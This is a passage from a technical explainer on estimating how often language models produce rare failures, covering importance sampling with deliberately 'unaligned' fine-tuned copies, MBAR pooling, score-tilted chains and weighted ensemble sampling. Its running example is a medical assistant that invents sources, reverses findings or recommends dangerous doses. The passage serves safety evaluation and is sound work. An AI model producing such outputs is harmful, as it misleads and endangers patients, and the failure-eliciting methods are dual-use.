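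A penalty that is easy to measure doesn't necessarily reveal missing modes. If all answers of one kind have the same weight, the KL divergence from the target is 1.75 for the earlier proposal, which covered invented sources, and 1.73 for the one that misses them, so the worse proposal gets a slightly lower penalty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can't recover modes that the surrogate neglects. The surrogate therefore has to give high scores to every kind of failure, though it may also give them to some harmless answers. In a preliminary test, they used a copy of the model trained to produce the word "connect" to estimate how often answers contained either that word or some other one. The errors grew as they added alternatives that the surrogate didn't cover.

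### How accurate it was

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with known frequencies, some as rare as 1 in a billion. They used GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most events were appearances of a particular token. Others required three tokens together or a high score from a profanity classifier.

Their measure of accuracy is the *quantile log error*, the 95th percentile of

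|log₁₀(estimated frequency / true frequency)|

over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

The more common measure, the average squared relative error, can be badly misleading here. Its true value is 812 for the proposal that misses invented sources, but in nine out of ten sets of 100 runs, the tester would calculate about 0.81, slightly better than the 0.90 for direct sampling. The quantile log error is just over 1, which correctly indicates that a typical estimate is off by about a factor of ten. But it excludes the worst 5% of runs, so it does not reflect the one run in a thousand whose estimate is 900 times too high.

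It also can't rank two methods that both return zero in more than 5% of runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. That choice can change which method looks best. In the paper's experiments, a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more, while a less biased method often did better when the penalties were about equal.

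Iterative Unalignment did well on single tokens, as measured by the quantile log error. For GPT-2 Small, with outputs of 50 tokens and frequencies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 draws to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, while direct sampling would need about 92 million. Including training, it used less than 1/800 of the computing time of direct sampling. With 128 draws, 95% of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were within a factor of about 15 on average.

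The gains were smaller for events that can happen in several ways. For outputs that contain "the", "was" and "connect" in any order, the method needed 4,096 draws against 805,000 for direct sampling, but training reduced the saving in computing time to a factor of 11. For events that occur a few times in 1,000 outputs, the method took far more computing time than direct sampling because of the training, so it would be a poor choice for measuring invented sources alone.

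These results show that a trained proposal can cover many different routes to a very rare event when the surrogate fits the event closely. An invented source, unlike a word, has no obvious surrogate. The outputs were also only 10 to 50 tokens long. In a different field, *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) found that samplers dropped modes more severely as the simulated system grew. Good coverage of short outputs may therefore not carry over to long answers.

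### Checks on the proposal's own samples

Several standard checks use only the draws and weights that the tester already has. The proposal that misses invented sources passes them all in a typical run:

| Check, applied to the failures | Typical run of 1,000 draws | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size, as a share of the failures drawn | 93% | 0.0005% |
| Relative standard error | 6% | 2,850% |
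| Chatterjee-Diaconis sample size | 4 | 212,000 |

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted draws that would carry the same information:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 250 failures in a typical run, it is 0.11² / 0.000052, or 233. It helps the tester find uneven weights among the failures that appeared, especially if calculated for each mode. For example, ten invented sources with an effective sample size of 1.4 would be not much better than one for estimating how often that mode occurs. Listing the modes separately also shows that the typical run contains no invented sources. The tester should then report that there is no estimate for that mode, not a frequency of zero. The rule of three doesn't help, because it gives an upper bound on how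 often the proposal invents sources, and the target may do so far more often. Listing the modes also can't reveal a missing mode that nobody thought to list.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) gives an extreme case from training samplers for known mathematical distributions. The target had eight peaks, and the sampler reproduced only one of them. It missed 87% of the target's probability, but its effective sample size was about 99% of the number of draws. Effective sample size is high when the importance weights are nearly equal, and they were nearly equal here because the sampler closely matched the target's shape around the one peak it sampled.

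The *Pareto k* diagnostic is meant to predict weights larger than any in the sample. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a curve to the largest weights, and the curve's shape parameter k describes how slowly its tail falls off. If k is below 0.5, the fitted curve has a finite variance. The estimates are still usable up to about 0.7 if the tester smooths the largest weights, but they are unreliable above that. If k is 1 or more, even the mean of the fitted curve is infinite.

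For rare failures, the tester should fit the curve to the failures alone. In a run of 1,000 draws, the method uses the 95 largest weights, which here all belong to good answers. Vehtari and colleagues suggest a version for the quantity being estimated, but here it only multiplies the failures' weights by √2, raising them from 0.0005 to 0.0007, still far below the good answers' 1.33.

Pareto k works best when the weights increase gradually. If a few invented sources appeared with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, a high k would give the tester good reason to expect a weight of 10. In the missed-mode run, no failure has a weight between 0.0005 and 1,000, so the curve has no intermediate weights to extrapolate from. Smoothing the weights can't repair the estimate either. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) notes that no change to the weights can correct for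 a proposal that is too far from the target.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, calculate how many draws an estimate needs. For rare failures the number is roughly e^L, where L is the KL divergence from the target's failures to the proposal:

L = the average, over failures drawn from the target, of log(the output's share of the target's failures / its probability under the proposal).

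For a single mode whose outputs all have the same weight, e^L is 1/q(A), the average number of draws it takes to see the mode once. That is 5 for reversed findings, 20 for dangerous doses and a million for invented sources. For all failures together, e^L is about 212,000.

Even 212,000 draws would miss invented sources 81% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a margin that grows with the spread of the log weights, and here the spread is very wide. Beh and colleagues replace the margin with an exact condition. The number of draws must be much larger than the weight of a typical failure from the target divided by the true failure rate. For an invented source, that ratio is 1,000/0.00111, or about 900,000.

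Calculating any of these numbers requires failures drawn from the target, which the tester lacks. Using the proposal's failures instead gives a required sample size of 4. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect this problem in any check that is itself an importance-sampling estimate. They also prove that, however badly the two distributions match, the estimated variance will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on that tolerance.

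Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate if the average is below, say, 1%. The missed-mode proposal passes this check, with an average of about 0.2%. They give a similar counterexample, in which the proposal picks a number from 1 to N at random and the target picks N just over half the time. All the weights are equal until N turns up.

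Another check is the average weight, which should be 1. Xu proves that if a sampler can't reach some region, the average settles at 1 minus the region's probability under the target. The check works well for truncation. In the top-p example, dropping the third token would lower the average to 0.8 at that step. But for a rare failure the shortfall is tiny. Without invented sources, the average is 0.999, and with 1,000 draws its standard error is 0.018. Reducing the standard error to half the shortfall would take 1.3 million draws, and by then an invented source would probably have appeared.

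No check computed from the proposal's own samples, however refined, can guarantee that no mode is missing. There could be a second case in which both models give every output the same probability as before, but the answers that the proposal rarely produces are harmless. The estimate of 1.1 in 10,000 would then be correct. Unless a draw lands among those answers, the two cases produce identical draws, weights and labels. So in 999 runs out of 1,000, any check that passes the correct estimate also passes the one that is ten times too low. A larger sample only moves the problem to modes that the proposal produces even less often. Xu proves a similar result for methods that choose where to evaluate the target. A second target can match the first at every point such a method evaluates and have nearly all its probability elsewhere.

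### Checks that use other samples

Xu also argues that finding a missing mode is easier than sampling from it, since a single example can be enough. The same is true of language models. If the tester has one invented source, perhaps from a user's complaint or a red-teaming log, a program can calculate its probability under both models. A weight of 1,000 for that failure, when the other failures have weights below 0.001, is a clear sign of poor coverage. The example doesn't have to be a random draw, because the tester uses it only to test the proposal, not to estimate a frequency. Several examples are better than one, since a single odd answer may have a large weight and still matter little. This check can only reveal kinds of failure that somebody has already found.

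*Mixing in the target* reduces the error but doesn't reliably reveal the mode. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 draws come from the target and the tester weights every draw against the mixture. The weight of an invented source falls from 1,000 to 9.9, and the relative standard error falls from 2,850% to 284%. But 90% of runs still contain no invented source. Most of the others contain just one, which makes the estimate nine times too high. Mixing does provide an upper bound that the altered copy alone can't. If a share λ of the draws comes from the target and a mode named in advance never appears in n draws, the tester can be 95% confident that its frequency is below 3/(λn). Here that bound is 3 in 100, which is too high to be very useful.

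A second proposal can reveal the missing mode if the tester builds it differently. Suppose a copy trained on examples of made-up references invents a source in 5% of its answers. In 1,000 draws it produces about 50, each with a weight of 0.02, which gives the correct frequency of 1 in 1,000. The disagreement between the two estimates shows that the first proposal missed something. Agreement would be weaker evidence that nothing was missed, because two copies may miss the same answers if they were built from the same examples or differ only in how strongly the tester steers them. When the tester pools samples from several proposals, an overlap matrix shows how well the proposals connect, but it can't reveal a mode that all of them miss.

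*A direct-sampling cross-check* is the simplest way to find a missing mode that is fairly common. If the failure rate were 1.1 in 10,000, then 10,000 direct draws would contain five or more failures only 0.5% of the time. In the medical example, they contain that many 98.6% of the time. The tester can also calculate weights for the direct draws before anyone labels them. An answer with a weight of 1,000 stands out when nearly all the others are close to 1.33, so people can read it first. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) makes the same distinction for the effective sample size, which can detect missing modes when calculated from target samples but not when calculated from samples of the model that approximates the target. Target samples may require a lot of computation in physics, but a language model's answers take about as much computation from the target as from an altered copy.

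The cross-check is much weaker for modes as rare as dangerous doses, because 10,000 direct draws usually include no examples of them. It can rule out a large error in the total but can't confirm the estimate for the rarest mode, even though importance sampling is most useful for modes that rare.

*Test events of known frequency* let the tester check the method where direct counting is impossible. Yang and colleagues obtained their reference frequencies by adding up probabilities instead of counting appearances. For a token v, the frequency equals

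the average, over answers drawn from the target, of the sum of p(v | text so far) over all positions up to the first appearance of v.

Every answer contributes to this average, including answers where v never appears. With about a million answers, the relative standard error was 0.74% for an event with a frequency of 4 in a billion. Direct counting would need about 100 billion answers to reach a relative standard error of 10% for an event with a frequency of 1 in a billion.

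A tester could pick a rare word, calculate its frequency this way, build a proposal for it and check whether the weighted estimate agrees. A large discrepancy could reveal wrong log-probabilities, truncation left on by mistake, or a badly tuned penalty. Events whose frequency can be calculated can also expose a flawed method that looks sound by its own standards. In one case, sampling chains guided by a score recorded no hits for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. But agreement on a rare word is only indirect evidence about the estimate for invented sources, because those need a different proposal, built with a surrogate that may miss some of them.

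## Combining several sampling distributions by multistate reweighting

If a proposal misses invented sources, a tester can build a second proposal that produces them. The tester then has answers from two altered copies of the model, usually alongside some direct draws, and each set is useful for different failure modes. *Multistate reweighting* combines all the sets into one estimate per mode.

The method comes from computational chemistry, and the statistics behind it go back to a 1985 paper by Vardi. *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states* (Shirts and Chodera, 2008) introduced its standard form, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). The derivation in that paper is difficult to follow. *Reweighting from the mixture distribution* (Shirts, 2017) gives a much simpler one, and Shirts credits the idea to a 1994 technical report by Geyer.

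### One pool of answers

Suppose the tester puts all the answers into one pool. If N_k of the N answers come from source k, a random answer from the pool has a probability of N_k/N of coming from that source. The pool is therefore a sample from a mixture:

p_mix(x) = (N₁/N) × p₁(x) + (N₂/N) × p₂(x) + … + (N_K/N) × p_K(x).

The rest is ordinary importance sampling with the mixture as the proposal. Each answer gets the weight

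w(x) = p(x) / p_mix(x),

and the estimated frequency of a mode is the sum of the weights of its answers, divided by N.

In the medical example, suppose the tester has 1,000 answers from each of three distributions. The first is the target. The second, which we call the misreporting copy, is the proposal that misses invented sources. It reverses findings in 20% of answers and recommends dangerous doses in 5%, but invents a source in only one answer in a million. The third, the inventing copy, is a new proposal that invents a source in 10% of answers and produces the other failures at the same rates as the target.

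Under the mixture, an invented source has a probability of (0.001 + 0.000001 + 0.1)/3 = 0.0337, so its weight is 0.001/0.0337 = 0.0297. As before, this assumes that all the answers in a mode have the same weight. The last four columns give relative standard errors, with 1,000 draws for each single source and 3,000 for the pool:

| Mode | Weight in the pool | Expected count in the pool | Target alone | Misreporting copy alone | Inventing copy alone | Pool |
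|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, invented source | 0.0297 | 101 | 100% | 3,160% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| B, reversed finding | 0.0015 | 200 | 316% | 6.3% | 316% | 6.3% |
| C, dangerous dose | 0.0006 | 50 | 1,000% | 13.8% | 1,000% | 13.8% |

The pool does at least as well as the best single source for every mode, and the tester doesn't have to know in advance which source is best. The pooled estimate of the total failure rate has a relative standard error of 8.5%, compared with 55% for 3,000 direct draws.

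Averaging three separate estimates would lose this advantage. For invented sources, the average would have a relative standard error of about 1,050%. Nearly all of that comes from the misreporting copy, where a single answer with an invented source has a weight of 1,000. In the pool, the same answer has a weight of 0.0297, because the inventing copy could easily have written it. This weight is the same whichever copy wrote the answer, and Shirts points out that one could forget where each sample came from and still get the same result.

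Since a third of the pool comes from the target, no weight can exceed 3. As with a single proposal, a rare mode that both copies miss will usually go unseen. One false flag can also outweigh all the real cases of a rare mode, so people should still check the 350 or so flagged answers.

The tester can also use the pool to study a model that contributed no answers to it. If the developer releases a new version of the target, the tester can compute that version's probability for each of the 3,000 labelled answers, divide by the same mixture probability, and estimate the new mode frequencies without generating or labelling anything. Shirts and Chodera do the same for physical conditions that nobody has simulated. But the limit of 3 no longer applies, because none of the answers come from the new version. The pool would also contain no examples of a kind of failure that only the new version produces.

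All these calculations require the probability of every answer under every source. If the sources are language models with accessible log-probabilities, the tester can compute the mixture directly, without solving any equations. MBAR is for sources whose probabilities are known only up to a constant factor.

### Tilting the target with a score

A *tilted distribution* is such a source. It makes high-scoring outputs more common without requiring a new model. If S(x) is the score of output x and b is the strength of the tilt, then

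p_b(x) = p(x) × e^(b S(x)) / Z(b),

where Z(b) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a program rates the references in each medical answer from 0 (nothing suspicious) to 3, and that answers score 3 exactly when they contain an invented source. With b = 2.3, each extra point multiplies an answer's probability by 10 before the division by Z:

| Score | Share of the target's answers | Share × 10^score | Share of the tilted distribution |
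|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.9 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.9 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 27% |

The third column adds up to 3.7, which is Z. The share of answers with invented sources rises from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 4. Answers with the same score keep the same proportions as under the target, which is rarely true of a fine-tuned copy.

Z was easy to calculate here only because the table gives the share of each score. A real tester doesn't know those shares and has to estimate Z. Since Z is the average of e^(b S(x)) under the target, the tester could average 10^score over direct draws. With 1,000 draws, this estimate has a relative standard error of 28%, because more than a quarter of Z comes from the one answer in 1,000 that scores 3.

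### Solving for the unknown constants

When all the sources are tilts of the same target, the target's own probability cancels from the weight:

w(x) = p(x) / [the sum over k of (N_k/N) × p(x) × e^(b_k S(x)) / Z_k]

= 1 / [the sum over k of (N_k/N) × e^(b_k S(x)) / Z_k].

The tester therefore needs only each answer's score, not its log-probability. The remaining unknowns are the constants Z_k.

To find them, Shirts uses the fact that importance weights average 1. This has to hold whichever source we reweight to, so for each source i the average of p_i(x)/p_mix(x) over the pool should be 1. Writing this out for a tilted distribution and solving for its constant gives the MBAR equations:

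Z_i = the sum over all answers n of e^(b_i S_n) / D_n,

where S_n is the score of answer n, and

D_n = the sum over k of N_k × e^(b_k S_n) / Z_k.

Each source has one equation, and every constant appears in all of them through D_n, so the tester has to solve them together. The equations determine the constants only up to a common factor, because doubling every Z leaves them true. The target is the tilt with b = 0, so its constant must be 1, which fixes the factor.

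Shirts and Chodera describe a simple procedure that converges from any starting values:

1. Set every Z to 1.
2. Calculate D_n for every answer in the pool.
3. Use these to calculate a new Z for every source.
4. Divide all the constants by the target's, so that the target's is 1 again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the constants stop changing. A convenient rule is to stop when no log Z changes by more than one part in 10 million.
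6. Estimate the frequency of mode A as the sum of 1/D_n over the answers in A.

Suppose the tester has 1,000 answers from the target and 1,000 independent ones from the tilted distribution in the table. On average, 1,143 of them score 0, 333 score 1, 252 score 2 and 271 score 3. With these counts, successive estimates of Z are 1, 2.31, 3.02, 3.38 and 3.55, converging to 3.70. With Z at 3.70, 1/D for an answer with an invented source is 1/271,270, so 271 such answers give a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The estimate of Z has a relative standard error of about 4%, compared with 28% from direct draws alone.

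Shirts and Chodera report that, for large independent samples, MBAR has the lowest variance of any known estimator that uses this kind of data. This result depends on giving each source k a mixture share of N_k/N, its fraction of the total samples. Dorman and colleagues print the shares as 1/N_k, which must be a slip, because those shares don't add up to 1 and would favour the sources with the fewest samples. The error probably didn't affect their results, since they used a standard MBAR program.

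### Chains of similar answers

The equations require samples from the tilted distributions. These are harder to draw than ordinary samples from the language model, because the tilt depends on the score of the complete answer, while the model generates one token at a time.

Dorman and colleagues use *transition path sampling*, a method that physicists developed for rare events in molecules. It starts with any answer, cuts it at a random point, keeps the text before the cut and has the target model write a new ending. If the new answer scores at least as high as the old one, the new answer replaces it. If the new answer scores d points lower, the method accepts it with probability e^(−bd), which is about one time in ten for a one-point drop when b = 2.3. Otherwise the old answer stays and counts again. When answers vary in length, the acceptance rule also includes the ratio of the old length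 to the new. Repeating these steps produces a chain of answers that, in the long run, follows the tilted distribution.

The target's probabilities also cancel from the acceptance rule, so Dorman and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use the method through an ordinary API, without access to the model's parameters. The API would have to let them supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

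The price is that neighbouring answers in a chain share much of their text. The *statistical inefficiency* g measures how many chain steps carry as much information as one independent sample:

g = 1 + 2 × (the sum over k ≥ 1 of the correlation between scores k steps apart).

If the correlation is 0.98 after one step, 0.98² after two steps and so on, then g is 99, and 400,000 steps are equivalent to only about 4,000 independent answers. Shirts and Chodera recommend keeping about one sample in every g, because treating correlated samples as independent can make their error formula severely understate the uncertainty.

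Li, Van Koten and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis*, derived an error formula that allows for correlation between samples and shows how much each source of error contributes to the total. They tested it on two chemistry simulations. For methane dissolving in water, the predicted error was within 5% of the actual spread across 20 repeated runs. For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, the actual spread was 3.7 times the prediction, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating how long the correlations last. A tester who relies on one set of chains could underestimate the error in the same way, so it is safer to measure it by repeating the whole procedure.

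Li and colleagues also found that discarding several of the worst alanine sources cut the actual error to a third, even though it left less data. A chain that hardly moves can therefore make the pooled estimate worse. This may be because MBAR weights each source by its number of samples, as if all the samples were independent.

### Whether the sources overlap

MBAR estimates the constants by comparing how often different sources produce similar answers. If the sources fall into two groups with no answers in common, the groups can't be compared with each other. All the equations would still hold if every constant in one group were multiplied by ten, but the estimated frequencies in that group's part of the pool would change tenfold relative to the rest.

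The solution is unique if the sources form a connected network through their overlaps, a condition that Li and colleagues state formally. Two sources needn't overlap directly if a chain of overlapping sources connects them. In theory, tilted distributions always satisfy this condition, because each gives some probability to every output the target can produce. In a finite sample, though, the connection can depend on only a few outputs.

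An *overlap matrix* shows how strong the connections are. Its entry for sources i and j is the average, over answers from source j, of

N_i p_i(x) / (the sum over k of N_k p_k(x)).

This is the probability that an answer from source j would be attributed to source i based on the answer alone. Dorman and colleagues require at least 0.03 between neighbouring sources, a rule of thumb from Klimovich and colleagues' guidelines for chemistry simulations.

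In the example with reference scores, the target and the tilt with a factor of 10 per point have an overlap of 0.27 when the sample sizes are equal. If the tester instead used a factor of 1,000 per point, 99% of the tilted answers would contain an invented source, but the overlap with the target would be only 0.006. Using both tilts solves this problem because the weaker tilt connects the target and the stronger tilt, with overlaps of 0.27 and 0.22 respectively.

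A source that misses a mode can still pass this check. With equal sample sizes, the misreporting copy has an overlap of 0.43 with the target because both produce mostly good answers.

### Hard words in children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested the whole procedure on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to know how often it writes text that is hard to read, and how often it writes text that is unusually probable or improbable. Each completion followed the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc" and had 100 tokens, with the temperature set to 1.

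One score was the log-probability of the completion. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the level of schooling needed to read a text:

index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

Text made of four-letter words in eight-word sentences has an index of 1.4, which suits a child of five or six. The index was capped at 15, just above university level, partly because chains became stuck on extreme values.

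Each end of each score's range had ten tilts of increasing strength. Ten chains each ran for 40,000 steps at every tilt, starting each new tilt from their last answer under the previous one. This gave about 8 million answers per score, to which 200,000 direct draws were added.

They then removed samples that might not represent the tilted distribution. They discarded the first 10% of each run as burn-in, because a chain takes time to settle, and dropped every tilt with a Gelman-Rubin statistic of 1.1 or more. This statistic compares the spread between chains with the spread within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. About 7 million answers remained.

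The comparison used 4.2 million completions drawn directly from the model. Both methods generated roughly 400 million tokens, because rewriting an ending takes only about 50 tokens on average.

The direct draws contained few or no examples in the tails of either distribution. MBAR estimated probabilities there that were orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach, with much narrower intervals relative to the estimates. With four other prompts and shorter chains, it again reached further into the tails in every case except the low end of the readability index for one prompt, which probably needed different tilts. Choosing tilts by hand would be impractical for thousands of prompts, so Dorman and colleagues suggest that a program could adjust them automatically.

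The 96% intervals came from 100 bootstrap replicates, each of which repeated the entire analysis on a set of chains drawn at random with replacement. Resampling whole chains preserves the correlation within each one, but ten chains are a small sample for estimating an interval.

To check whether the chains were long enough, Dorman and colleagues compared the final estimates with those from the first half of each run. In parts of the tails, the change was nearly as large as the final estimate. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. That conclusion is reasonable if the first half gave about twice the final value. But a change of this size could also mean that the first half gave almost nothing and that the estimate might still have been rising when the run ended.

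The sampled texts that scored hardest on the index were strings of repeated syllables rather than sophisticated stories. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend whose name begins "Trurururu" and continues for dozens more syllables. A single 100-letter nonsense word among 50 ordinary words raises the index from 1.4 to about 10. The frequency of high scores therefore partly measures how often this repetition fault occurs. To estimate the frequency of each failure mode separately, a tester still has to read and label the high-scoring answers.

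The rewriting method rarely cuts an answer near its beginning, and the algorithm as printed never changes the first generated token. This experiment could hardly reveal that weakness, because its prompt broke off in the middle of "rhinoceros", where the next token is almost certain. With a harmful request, the first word may decide whether the model refuses, so a tester would have to allow cuts before that word.

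### When the only score is "failed" or "didn't fail"

Most failure modes have a label instead of a score. The tester could set S to 1 for an answer with an invented source and to 0 otherwise. Tilting by a factor of 1,000 would then give an excellent distribution, in which half the answers contain an invented source.

Those answers are hard for the chain to reach. Until it finds its first invented source, every new ending has the same score as the old one, so the chain accepts them all and does no better than direct sampling. After that, it accepts only one in 1,000 of the proposed endings that lack an invented source, so it gets stuck on variations of the same example. A weaker tilt doesn't help, because there are no intermediate scores to guide the chain towards a failure.

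Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend tilting by a smoother score that tends to rise as the failure gets closer, such as the number of words that suggest unsafe content. For dangerous doses, the tester might use the recommended dose divided by the safe maximum. The score only guides the sampling. The tester still applies the yes-or-no label at the end and adds up 1/D_n over the answers that fail. With several failure modes, each can have its own score and set of tilts, and MBAR can pool the samples from all of them.

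Yang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small, estimating how often particular tokens appear in outputs of ten tokens. As the score they used the average log-probability of the token over all positions, which varies smoothly even when the token doesn't appear. They ran ten chains through ten tilts and added direct draws, for a total of 128,000 answers per estimate. They compared the results with reference frequencies and with Iterative Unalignment, the method that trains a copy of the model to fail:

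| Token | Reference frequency | Chains with MBAR | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 |
| atten | 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 |
| iminary | 1.8 in a million | 0 | 2.4 in a million |
| sembly | 1.2 in 10 million | 0 | 0.9 in 10 million |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 in 100 million | 0 | 1.3 in 100 million |

The chains never produced any of the three rarest tokens, although Yang and colleagues gave them 1.38 times the computing time of Iterative Unalignment, including its training. Yang and colleagues also warn that chains can pass the Gelman-Rubin check without ever reaching the event. The statistic stays near 1 when the chains agree about the score, even if all of them miss the event.

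Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to the difficulty of finding isolated kinds of answers by rewriting endings. The hit rates suggest that the tilts were also too weak or the score too poor a guide. "Mere" was only 1.7 times as common in the samples as in ordinary output, and "atten" about six times. Even if "iminary" had also become six times as common, 128,000 answers would have contained only one or two cases on average. Yang and colleagues used the same tilts for every token, without tuning them, so this test doesn't show how well the method can do. But the two estimates above zero were reasonable, which suggests that the problem was in the sampling rather than the weighting.

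Dorman and colleagues propose *parallel tempering* as one remedy but didn't test it. It runs chains with different tilts side by side and occasionally swaps their current answers. A swap always goes through if it gives the higher-scoring answer to the more strongly tilted chain. Otherwise it goes through with probability e^(−Δb × ΔS), where Δb is the difference in tilt and ΔS the difference in score. A strongly tilted chain that keeps repeating one syllable can pass its text to a less tilted chain and start again from more ordinary text. Swapping should help less when no chain has found the failure.

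They also suggest models that can fill in the middle of a text, which could change the opening of an answer without discarding the rest. A fine-tuned or jailbroken copy of the model could also write the new endings, but the acceptance rule would then require log-probabilities from both models, so the method would lose its advantage for outside testers. If the copy reproduced the tilted distribution perfectly, the tester could draw independent answers from it instead of running a chain.

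Neither experiment used failure modes that a judge has to label, and both models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments provide little evidence about how accurate MBAR would be for invented sources or dangerous doses in a large model. For a developer with access to log-probabilities, pooling answers from several altered copies of the model seems more promising than running chains, because the answers are independent and there are no constants to estimate.

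### Reweighting groups that don't overlap

Sometimes a tester has good samples of several kinds of failure but no samples in between. Monmarché (2026), in *General-purpose post-sampling reweighting method for multimodal target measures*, proposes a way to estimate the relative frequencies of these failures without drawing more samples. The method assumes that an earlier search has found each kind of failure and sampled it well.

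It begins by fitting a probability distribution ν_k to the samples in each group k. It then chooses the groups' shares so that the mixture of these fitted distributions is as close as possible to the target, as measured by the KL divergence. If the groups don't overlap, the answer has a simple form:

share of group k ∝ exp(the average over its samples of log(p(x) / ν_k(x))).

The ratio p(x)/ν_k(x) is an importance weight, so the formula takes the geometric mean of the weights, whereas ordinary importance sampling takes the arithmetic mean. If the fit is perfect, all the weights in a group are equal and the two means agree. Otherwise the geometric mean is lower. Suppose half the samples with invented sources have a weight of 0.0001 and half have a weight of 0.0019. The arithmetic mean is 0.001, which is the true frequency, but the geometric mean is 0.00044. If the fit for reversed findings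 is perfect, invented sources will seem 4.4 times as common as reversed findings instead of ten times.

Monmarché tested the method on simple benchmarks, where it corrected wrong shares among well-separated groups. The method was designed for continuous quantities, such as the positions of atoms, and at most a few dozen groups. For text, fitting ν_k would mean something like training a separate language model on each group, and small errors in the fit add up over a long answer. For 500-token answers, if the average log ratio is too low by 0.012 per token for one group and by 0.010 for another, the estimate of their relative frequency will be wrong by a factor of 2.7.

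With a trained model for each group, a tester could also draw new answers and use ordinary importance weights, which don't have this bias. The geometric mean may still be a useful check because it is less sensitive to a few very large weights.

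## Moving the sampling effort during generation

A tester can also leave the model unchanged and choose which answers to continue while the model is still writing them. Most medical answers show no sign of trouble halfway through, so finishing every one wastes effort. *Weighted ensemble sampling* finishes fewer of these and generates several endings for answers that look suspicious. Huber and Kim introduced the method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. The tester calculates the weights by tracking which answers were dropped and which were given several endings, so the method needs no log-probabilities, only a model that will continue an unfinished answer.

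### One round, step by step

The tester starts N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats four steps every few tokens:

1. *Extend.* The original model continues every partial answer by a fixed number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
2. *Group.* A program sorts the partial answers into groups that should have similar chances of ending in failure.
3. *Copy or drop.* The tester gives each group a number of places, at least one for every group that isn't empty. The program fills them by drawing partial answers from the group with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
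4. *Reassign weights.* Each copy gets the group's total weight divided by its number of places.

Suppose there are eight partial answers with a weight of 1/8 each. Six look harmless and two contain an odd-looking reference. If each group gets four places, the round looks like this:

| Group | Partial answers before | Total weight | Places | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing suspicious | 6 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.1875 |
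| Odd-looking reference | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.0625 |

The weights still add up to 1, but half the remaining effort now goes to a quarter of the probability. At least two of the harmless-looking answers disappear. The model then writes a separate ending for each copy, so copies of the same opening can end differently.

A judge labels the completed answers, and the estimated frequency of a failure mode is the sum of the weights of the answers labeled with it.

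### Why the grouping can't bias the estimate

Let ψ be the chance that a partial answer ends in mode A if the original model finishes it, and let

S = the sum of weight × ψ over all partial answers.

At the start, every answer is empty, so every ψ equals f(A), so S does too. At the end, ψ is 1 for answers in the mode and 0 for the rest, so S is the estimate. The estimate is therefore right on average if neither extending nor copying answers changes S on average.

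Extending a partial answer doesn't change its average chance of failure, ψ, because ψ is already an average over everything the model might write next. If a partial answer has a 4% chance of failure, extending it may move that chance to 0% or 40%, but the average over possible extensions stays at 4%.

For copying, take a group with total weight W and n places. Each place goes to partial answer i with probability wᵢ/W, and the copy gets the weight W/n. The group's expected contribution to S is

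n × (W/n) × the sum of (wᵢ/W) × ψᵢ = the sum of wᵢψᵢ,

which is what it was before. Both W and n cancel, so any grouping will do, even a random one or one that changes from round to round. It must use only what the model has written so far, and no group may lose all its places, because its weight would then vanish.

The grouping does affect the variance. Liu and colleagues show that copying adds

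the sum, over groups, of (W²/n) × (variance of ψ within the group).

In the example, suppose the two suspicious answers each have a 4% chance of failure and the other six have none, so the correct estimate from here is 0.01. With the groups in the table, ψ doesn't vary within a group, so copying adds no variance. Finishing four copies of weight 0.0625 instead of two answers of weight 0.125 halves the variance of the final estimate, from 0.0012 to 0.0006. If the program had put one suspicious answer in each group, the variance would be 0.00124, slightly worse than the 0.0012 from doing nothing. The average estimate is 0.01 in all three cases.

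### Choosing the groups

Ideally, all the partial answers in a group would have the same ψ, but ψ is unknown. One substitute is to group them by the score that defines the failure, computed on the unfinished text. Liu and colleagues set the first boundary between groups at the median score, the next at the cutoff for the top quarter, the next at the cutoff for the top eighth, and so on. This divides the few high-scoring answers more finely than the rest.

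This score works poorly early in an answer, when most failures haven't started to show, so they first group answers by the model's internal activations, which can contain early signs of how the answer will end. They average the activations over the tokens generated so far, compress them to 32 numbers and cluster them into 12 groups. Later in the answer they switch to the score. Outside testers can't see the activations of most commercial models, so they would have to use the score throughout or find another signal, such as text embeddings.

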